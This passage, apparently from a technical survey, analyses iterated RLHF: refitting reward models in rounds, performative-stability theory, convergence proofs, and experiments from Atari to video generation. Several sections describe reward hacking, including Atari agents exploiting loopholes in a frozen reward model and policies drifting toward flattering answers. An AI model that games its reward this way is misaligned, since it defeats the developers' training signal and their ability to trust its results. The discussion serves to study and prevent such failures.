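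Developers cannot detect this kind of error by asking the same evaluators whether the new policy is better. Casper and colleagues note that human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, so when one fails, the other tends to fail too. Gold-model experiments cannot reveal the error either.

### Refitting a straight line in every round

Even if evaluators are always right, the rounds may not settle. In the earlier example, the true reward for a feature t was t − t²/4 and the reward model was a straight line. A line fitted to samples centered on m had a slope of 1 − m/2. Suppose developers refit the line in each round using only the latest samples, then restart the policy from the reference distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting that distribution by the new line moves its mean to the slope divided by β, so

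m_next = (1 − m/2)/β

The mean stops changing when it reaches 2/(2β + 1). This is also the mean of the best possible policy for the penalized true objective. Whether the rounds get there depends on β, because each round multiplies the distance from this point by −1/(2β):

| β | Means in successive rounds | Resting point | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 2/3 | Converges |
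| 0.5 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | Alternates forever |
| 0.25 | 0, 4, −4, 12, −20 | 4/3 | Diverges |

At β = 0.5, the first fitted line slopes upward in the feature, and the policy overshoots to the peak of the true reward. The true reward curve is flat there, so the next fitted line is flat too, and the policy returns to where it began. The penalized true objective is −0.25 at both ends of this cycle and +0.25 at the fixed point between them. More labels per round would not help, since these calculations already assume unlimited data.

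Pooling the batches helps. At β = 0.5, a line fitted to equal batches centered on 0 and 2 has a slope of 1/2, which moves the policy mean to 1. Adding the batch from that policy leaves the slope unchanged, so the successive policy means are 0, 2, 1 and 1. At β = 0.25, pooling prevents the divergence, but the means are 0, 4, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and then rise slowly towards 4/3.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this benefit. Training on a weighted combination of past datasets has the same resting points as training on the latest one. Under the paper's assumptions, retraining on the latest data is guaranteed to converge if a measure of feedback strength is below 1, and averaging the last two datasets raises that limit to about 1.155. The straight-line example does better than this worst-case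 guarantee. It converges for any β above 0.25 when the last two batches are averaged, but requires β above 0.5 when only the latest batch is used.

Developers can also move the policy only part of the way to the new optimum in each round. If they continue from the current policy and stop halfway, the example converges at β = 0.25, and at β = 0.5 it reaches the resting point in one round. Real training runs often stop short of the optimum anyway, so they may be steadier than the full recursion suggests.

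With the t² term added to the reward model, the policy reaches its optimum after one round and stays there. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more generally that if a model can fit every input separately, changing how often each input appears does not change the exact fit, as long as every input still appears. The alternation in the table therefore comes from misspecification. With limited data, a flexible reward model can still miss answers that have almost disappeared, like C.

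### Stable points and good policies

The retraining recursion fits into the wider theory in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies models that change the data on which developers later retrain them. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is called performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce.

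One of their examples shows how the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. A coin's chance of heads depends partly on a feature and partly on the forecast itself. Suppose the feature alone shifts the chance by 0.2 in either direction, and each unit of shift in the forecast adds 0.2. The stable forecast shifts by 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, which matches the actual chances. The optimal forecast shifts by 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 0.33, which is slightly wrong but makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

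In RLHF, the reward model is the predictor, and the policy optimized against it determines which answers evaluators see. A reward model is stable if labeling that policy's answers and refitting would give developers the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

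*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) expresses the condition as a ratio, ρ, of the strength of the feedback to the curvature of the loss. Retraining converges if ρ is below 1. In the straight-line example, the corresponding ratio is 1/(2β), so weakening the KL penalty strengthens the feedback. When ρ is well above 1, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning it is as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient solution. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) illustrates that there may be no stable model at all when a tiny change in the model causes a jump in the data.

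Cyclic preferences can also keep the policy changing from round to round. In the earlier example with three evaluators, the reward model favored whichever answer usually beats the one the sampler returned most often. Giving all three answers equally often is a stable point. But if the reference policy also treats them equally, small departures from an even split grow each round whenever β is below about 0.38, and the policy then moves from y₁ to y₃ to y₂ and back to y₁.

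Stability is easier to achieve if the deployed model can be chosen at random from several. Farina and Perdomo showed in earlier work that some such mixture is always stable, however the models affect the data. Developers can find one with any "no-regret" method, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Refitting to all past batches is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex, which justifies pooling more generally. Farina and Perdomo have since reduced the number of deployments needed to roughly d log(1/ε) for d parameters and accuracy ε, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. In RLHF, each deployment is a round of labeling, so a reward model that is linear in 4,000 features could need thousands of rounds. Developers typically run only a few.

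A reward model can also reach a stable point while still underrating some answers. The reward model that scores C at −3 is very nearly stable, although its policy has a regret of 0.39. That policy almost never produces C, so correcting the score would lower the average loss on the policy's own pairs by only about 0.000045 nats. A developer who saw the loss and the policy stop changing between rounds could easily conclude that nothing was left to fix.

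### When the policy changes its evaluators

All the recursions above assume that evaluators keep the same preferences from round to round. If people get used to a policy's style and start to prefer it, the labels themselves shift. Hardt analyzes feedback of this kind for predictors in general. Applied to reward models, his recursion is

r_next = s + γ · r̂

where s is the part of people's judgment that does not depend on the model, and γ measures how far their judgment follows the current scores. (Hardt writes β for γ.) For γ between 0 and 1, the scores settle at s/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 they are twice as large as s. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the policy tilts twice as strongly, as if developers had halved the KL penalty.

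If γ is 1 or more, the scores keep growing. Hardt shows that penalizing large scores can restore convergence, even when feedback is much stronger than the stable signal. The size of the scores then depends on the penalty, but their ranking still follows s. Earlier convergence results applied mainly to models with little influence on their data.

The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if feedback is equally strong for every answer. Suppose a good answer has a stable value of 2 and causes no feedback, while a flattering one has a stable value of 1 and γ = 0.6. On a scale where an ordinary answer stays at 0, the flattering answer ends up at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 and overtakes the good one. Hardt allows for uneven feedback and notes that the result may not align with the stable signal. His examples are mostly recommendations and similar predictions, so how strongly RLHF evaluators adapt to a policy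 still has to be measured.

He also finds that keeping old data can slow convergence. When a language model is retrained for ten rounds on equal amounts of real text and its own output, about 0.1% of the initial error remains if each round uses only new data. If each round instead adds to a growing pool that began at the size of one batch, 34% remains. Pooling does less harm to reward models as long as evaluators keep the same standards, because old human comparisons then stay valid, while the language model's old output is faulty.

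### What the 2026 convergence proofs assume

Two proofs from 2026 concern repeated training of language models directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study SAIL, a method that samples pairs from the current policy, collects preferences and updates the policy with a DPO-style objective. They assume that

- the policy is a weighted sum of fixed features passed through a softmax, with the weights confined to a ball around their starting values;
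- the policy's samples are informative about every weight, throughout that ball;
- the objective is smooth, with a sufficiently small constant;
- gradient estimates are unbiased and have limited variance.

The smoothness constant that follows from the first assumption is too large to give a useful rate, so the analysis assumes a smaller one. The requirement for informative samples matters most here, because it rules out a policy that no longer produces the answers needed to learn some of the weights.

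Wu and colleagues prove that the original SAIL objective has a single well-behaved peak only near the starting policy, where β times the distance moved is below about 0.174. Since the features have length at most 1, the policy's implicit rewards for any two answers in this region differ by at most 0.35, so the policy cannot predict a preference stronger than 59%. To cover the whole ball, they add a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the policy stops giving answers that the reference policy gives. With a large enough penalty, the method comes within ε of the best value of the new objective using about (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples.

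This penalty discourages the loss of diversity, though it may do little for rare answers. If C nearly disappeared, the penalty would grow by only 0.07 nats. The objective also differs from the true reward, because it measures how well the policy's implicit reward predicts preferences between the policy's own answers. As with the optimal coin forecast, the objective could therefore improve if the policy produced pairs that are easier to predict. In the experiment closest to the theory, which trained only the last layer of LLaMA-3 8B, the strongest penalty raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers from 5% to 13%.

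The other proof, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, covers training without outside labels. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model assigns to it. Each round tilts the current policy by this reward, which raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalizes. They assume that the available policies include the optimum of each round, that the model's top answer always has at least some minimum probability c, and that it stays ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin.

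Under these assumptions, the share of prompts on which the model is not yet confident in its own top answer is at most proportional to

(1/√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

where n is the number of samples per round, T the number of rounds, and κ₀ the average of one over the starting model's probability for its top answer. Fu and colleagues emphasize that the second term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so a poor start stops mattering. But c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, so 1/√c is never smaller than √κ₀. Additional rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. For long answers, c is also tiny. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, and the bound becomes informative only with more than a billion samples per round.

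The theorem is also about the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models, which is plausible where a model's most likely answer is usually correct. In the four-answer example it isn't, because the reference policy's most likely answer is A, the ordinary one. At β = 0.5, two rounds of self-rewarding raise A from 60% to 98% of the output, while the average true reward falls from 0.39 to 0.02.

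## Experiments with retraining in rounds

In theory, new labels in each round correct the reward model's scores for answers it overrates but can miss answers it underrates, and repeated retraining may never converge. Experiments can show how much these problems matter in practice. The first experiments used video games and simulated robots, where the task's own score serves as the true reward. Later ones used language models and a video generator.

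### Early evidence from games and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from comparisons of video clips lasting one or two seconds. Normally the agent kept practicing while evaluators compared its recent clips, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far. In one test, the researchers instead collected every comparison at the beginning of training. Both versions used the same number of simulated labels, 700 for each robotics task and generally 5,500 for each Atari game.

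Reward models trained only on early clips did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward. The early clips probably contained much more evidence that losing points is bad than that scoring is good, because a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins very few.

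Since the number of labels was equal, the difference must come from when the researchers collected them and what the agent was doing at the time. But this is an extreme case, because the early clips came from an agent that had barely begun to learn. A language model fine-tuned on demonstrations already gives reasonable answers, so comparisons from its first version should remain more useful.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) made a similar comparison with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four texts. In the offline version, all the texts came from the original model. In the online version, labelers also judged the current policy's texts during PPO, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. They collected new labels fastest at the start, and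 had about three quarters of those planned for the PPO run by its halfway point.

The benefit of retraining in rounds depended on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online policy over the offline policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. For policies that learned from 5,000 labels to continue a passage from a book in a positive or descriptive style, labelers preferred the online policy only 50% and 52% of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data. Language models can learn to recognize positive writing from a few labels, so a reward model built on a language model can probably also judge positive text from a new policy.

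Online labels did not remove every fault. The summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences from the original text and skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. One possible explanation, according to Ziegler and colleagues, is that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. New labels would not correct this kind of labeler error.

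Researchers later used retraining in rounds for chat assistants. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Bai and colleagues adopted it in 2022 to make their reward model more robust and better calibrated. They attributed the model's problems to a lack of training data among high-scoring answers, and they restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model in every round. Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as widely adopted in industry, but the papers they cite for this date from 2019 to 2022, so they are not evidence of how laboratories train their current models.

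### Reusing a reward model with a new agent

A reward model that worked well for one policy may fail for another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play, 500 collected before the main training and the rest during it. In most experiments, the researchers used the game's score to decide which clip was better. After a successful run, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

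The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, which should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games the learned reward kept rising while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces one of these curves as an example of an agent gaming its reward.

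The frozen reward model had been trained on clips from the first agent. If that agent began to use a loophole, the loophole appeared in its clips and the labels penalized it. A new agent can find a loophole that the first one never tried. Another possible explanation is that the first agent was optimizing a reward that kept changing, whereas the new one had 50 million steps to find flaws in a fixed target. Training the first agent further against the frozen reward model would help distinguish the two explanations.

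Under either explanation, a good final policy doesn't show that its reward model is safe to reuse. In RLHF, this applies to developers who start a new training run with an old reward model, and to those who download one that someone else fitted to a different policy. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments also suggest this, although the mismatch there was in base models and prompts.

Training the reward model and the policy together didn't prevent exploitation entirely. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop for a while as the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. Leike and colleagues point out that feedback on an agent's behavior always comes after the behavior, which is too late for outcomes that must never happen, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. They suggest also asking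 people about hypothetical situations, so that the reward model is accurate about behavior the agent has never tried.

Without demonstrations, agents in the same experiments made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and additional labels did not help in Hero. These games are hard to explore, so the agents' clips rarely showed behavior worth rewarding. The excellent answer C in the four-answer example has the same problem. Demonstrations helped greatly in all three games.

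Ibarz and colleagues also generated extra labels by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the human expert and marking the expert's as better. This improved results in those three games but worsened them in Breakout, because the expert had not tunneled behind the wall, which is a strong strategy.

### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues tracked overoptimization over four rounds of RLHF, using a gold model much as Coste and colleagues did. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their learned reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers fitted a new reward model to these labels and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions with eight random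 seeds.

They varied three parts of this procedure:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the reward model | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling worked best |
| Reward that PPO maximizes | Latest reward model; average score of all models so far; lowest score of any model so far; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter models |
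| Policy at the start of each round | Reference policy; latest policy; a mixture of old and new weights | The reference policy was most robust |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference. The zero point is a convention, so the size of the fall matters more than the sign. By the fourth round, every way of combining the comparisons prevented this collapse, as long as the policy restarted from the reference.

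With pooled data and restarts, the gap between learned and gold reward shrank from round to round, and the policy achieved a higher gold score at a given distance from the reference. The gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four. The scores did not alternate as they did in the straight-line example, but this is not guaranteed. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy PPO finds, which violates a condition of the convergence theorem in *Performative Prediction*.

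The KL penalty barely constrained the policy in these experiments. At β = 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from the reference loses only 0.02 points of reward. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats, while the policies in the PILAF experiments ended between 12 and 35 nats from the reference. The two set-ups are too different for an exact comparison, but a policy trained with an ordinary penalty may never reach the range where the choice of method matters most.

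Average scores can also hide disagreement on the highest-scoring answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of learned scores with the distribution of gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence in every round, and it rose fastest in the first round.

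This statistic ignores which answer received which score. If the scores were spread symmetrically, a reward model that ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order would still have a discrepancy of zero. Low values are therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. In the final round, the version that used only the latest comparisons had a consistently low discrepancy, but pooling led to higher gold scores.

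### More labels or newer answers?

Pooling also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled version was trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the other two still used 1,000. If reward models here also need about 2,000 comparisons to clearly beat chance, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, only the pooled version ever had enough. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the size of the dataset. Their fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so older answers seem to have helped mainly by adding to the total.

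Comparing the first and fourth rounds of the version that used only the latest data gives better evidence that newer answers help. In both rounds, the reward model learned from 1,000 pairs and the policy started from the reference. The main difference was that the first round's pairs came from the reference policy, while the fourth round's came from an optimized one. The policy collapsed at high KL in the first round but not in the fourth. This suggests that on-policy pairs are better for a dataset of a given size, though this version had only four seeds.

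This result doesn't show that rounds are the best way to spend a labeling budget. Producing the policy sampled for the fourth set of pairs had already taken 3,000 labels. A developer with a budget of 4,000 labels would want to compare four rounds of 1,000 with a single round of 4,000 from the reference policy. Wolf and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the total improvement came from sampling the new policies.

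Pairing only answers from the same policy may also have limited the benefit of pooling, because evaluators never compared a first-round answer directly with a fourth-round answer. If the policies' answers barely overlap, the labels do not determine the difference in reward between rounds, so the reward model could still score overoptimized answers above ordinary ones.

Ziegler and colleagues had comparisons that could fill this gap. To measure progress, they regularly showed labelers two texts from the original model alongside two from the current policy, and they reused these labels as training data. Pairs of old and new answers would have been easy to add to the four-round experiment because its algorithm, as written, reuses the same prompts in every round, so each prompt already has an old answer to compare with a new one.

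### Combining reward models from different rounds

Developers can keep the reward model from each round and combine the models' scores instead of pooling comparisons. With 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the models' weights clearly improved on using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of pooling.

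Taking the lowest score protects against overrated answers but can leave underrated answers underrated. Suppose that in the four-answer example the first reward model scores the flattering answer D at 4 and the second scores it correctly at −2. With the average score of 1, D still makes up about 1% of the optimized policy's output at β = 0.5. With the lowest score, D's share falls to 0.002%.

Suppose the first model scores the excellent answer C at −3 and the second scores it correctly at 3. Taking the lowest score leaves C at −3, so it makes up only 0.001% of the output instead of the ideal 54%, and adding accurate models later cannot change that. Averaging gives C a score of 0, which raises its share to only about 0.3%, though each further accurate model would raise it more. Pooling the comparisons and fitting a new model avoids the problem, provided some of the comparisons include C.

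### Restarting the policy or continuing from the last one

Restarting from the reference policy in every round discards the previous round's optimization. Wolf and colleagues tried two ways of keeping it. One continued from the latest policy. The other, linear interpolation towards initialization, started each round from a weighted average of the parameters before and after the previous round's training. Neither did better than restarting with pooled data.

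Continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable method. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A version with the same sampling of comparisons improved in every round when it restarted from the reference, so poor data alone does not explain the failure. Interpolation improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover. It did better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues think it might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

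They attribute the failure to recover partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. This fits Razin and colleagues' result on reward variance, because even a perfect reward model provides little guidance if the policy gives almost the same bad answer every time. Restarting from the reference policy avoids this problem because that policy still gives varied answers. Restarting also means an error from an earlier round can affect the next policy only through the reward model.

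Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction experiments seem to contradict this, because their policies continued from stage to stage and still improved. But their first reward model was trained on nearly 280 times as many pairs as Wolf and colleagues' was, so their policies may never have collapsed in the same way. The two results are compatible if continuing is safe when each round stops early enough. Wolf and colleagues also recommend early stopping for any method that doesn't restart from the reference.

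Restarting makes every round repeat the same early improvements, which limits how far the policy can get in a fixed number of training steps. The compute required was modest at this scale, with four complete rounds taking about 35 hours on a single A100 GPU, but it would be a larger concern for the far bigger models that developers deploy.

### Refitting during the training of a video generator

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model far more often, before every step of the generator's training. The generator is Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter diffusion model that creates a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It works on a compressed numerical version of the video, called a latent. The reward model scores the latent directly because converting it to pixels first would be slow.

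The researchers first trained the generator against a fixed reward model. Without restraint, the learned reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15 and had collapsed by update 100. Adding a loss that kept the generator close to its training data slowed the decline in video quality. After 1,000 updates with this loss, the learned reward had risen from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of videos with noticeable motion had fallen from 68% to 28%.

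Su and colleagues call the cause "distributional escape". By update 500, the reward model gave the generator's latents an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the latents of videos from the dataset. In a larger sample from a fixed-reward run, the two groups were almost completely separate in the reward model's internal features. The generated videos lay in a high-scoring region where the reward model had no training data.

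This escape may not be as fast for text. A language model trained by PPO receives only a score for each answer, while the video generator receives the gradient of the reward, which indicates how to change each part of the latent to raise the score. Latents are also continuous, so the generator can exploit small changes that have no equivalent in a sequence of words.

CORE refits the reward model 10 times before each generator update, using the generator's latest videos. No evaluator watches them. Each refit takes a preferred and a less-preferred video from an existing dataset, VideoDPO, and adds a newly generated one for the same prompt. The loss is

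L = E[ −log σ(r(preferred) − r(generated)) ] + ½ E[ −log σ(r(preferred) − r(less preferred)) ]

The second term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on old labels. The first treats every generated video as worse than the preferred one, which could correct an overrated answer. If B were the preferred answer in the dataset and the policy produced D, the refit would push D's score below B's. But if the policy produced C, which is better than B, the refit would push C's score below B's too. The automatic labels in Breakout failed for a similar reason, since the demonstrations were not good enough to serve as a standard.

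CORE also changes what the generator optimizes. The reward stops affecting the generator's updates once its video scores as high as the matching preferred video, which happened on 44% of generator steps. Another term keeps the internal features of generated videos close to those of preferred ones. The next table gives results on VBench, a video benchmark. Motion is the percentage of videos with noticeable movement, and the average covers six measures of visual quality.

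| Training | Update | Motion | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Fixed reward model | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Refitted, without the new limits | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Same run, later | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CORE | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

Refitting on current samples was not enough without the new limits on the generator. Quality rose at first, but then the videos became nearly static. Such videos score well on measures of consistency between frames, which partly hides the decline. A second run with a higher learning rate ended the same way, with an average of 71.9.

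CORE avoided this collapse, but the limits on the generator may be a large part of the reason. No run listed in the appendix applies the same limits with a fixed reward model, so the experiment cannot show how much the refitting contributed. The gain in the average comes entirely from increased motion. The average of the other five measures fell from 84.1 to 83.5.

On the complete VBench benchmark, CORE raised the total score from 83.96 to 84.92, the highest of the methods compared. On VBench-2.0, which tests qualities such as physical realism and how closely a video follows its prompt, the total rose from 56.3 to 58.0.

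Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. The fixed-reward run in the diagnosis has an imaging quality of 67.1 at update 500, compared with 60.0 in the table above. The appendix also lists two runs with CORE's complete generator objective at update 600. Their six measures average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model.
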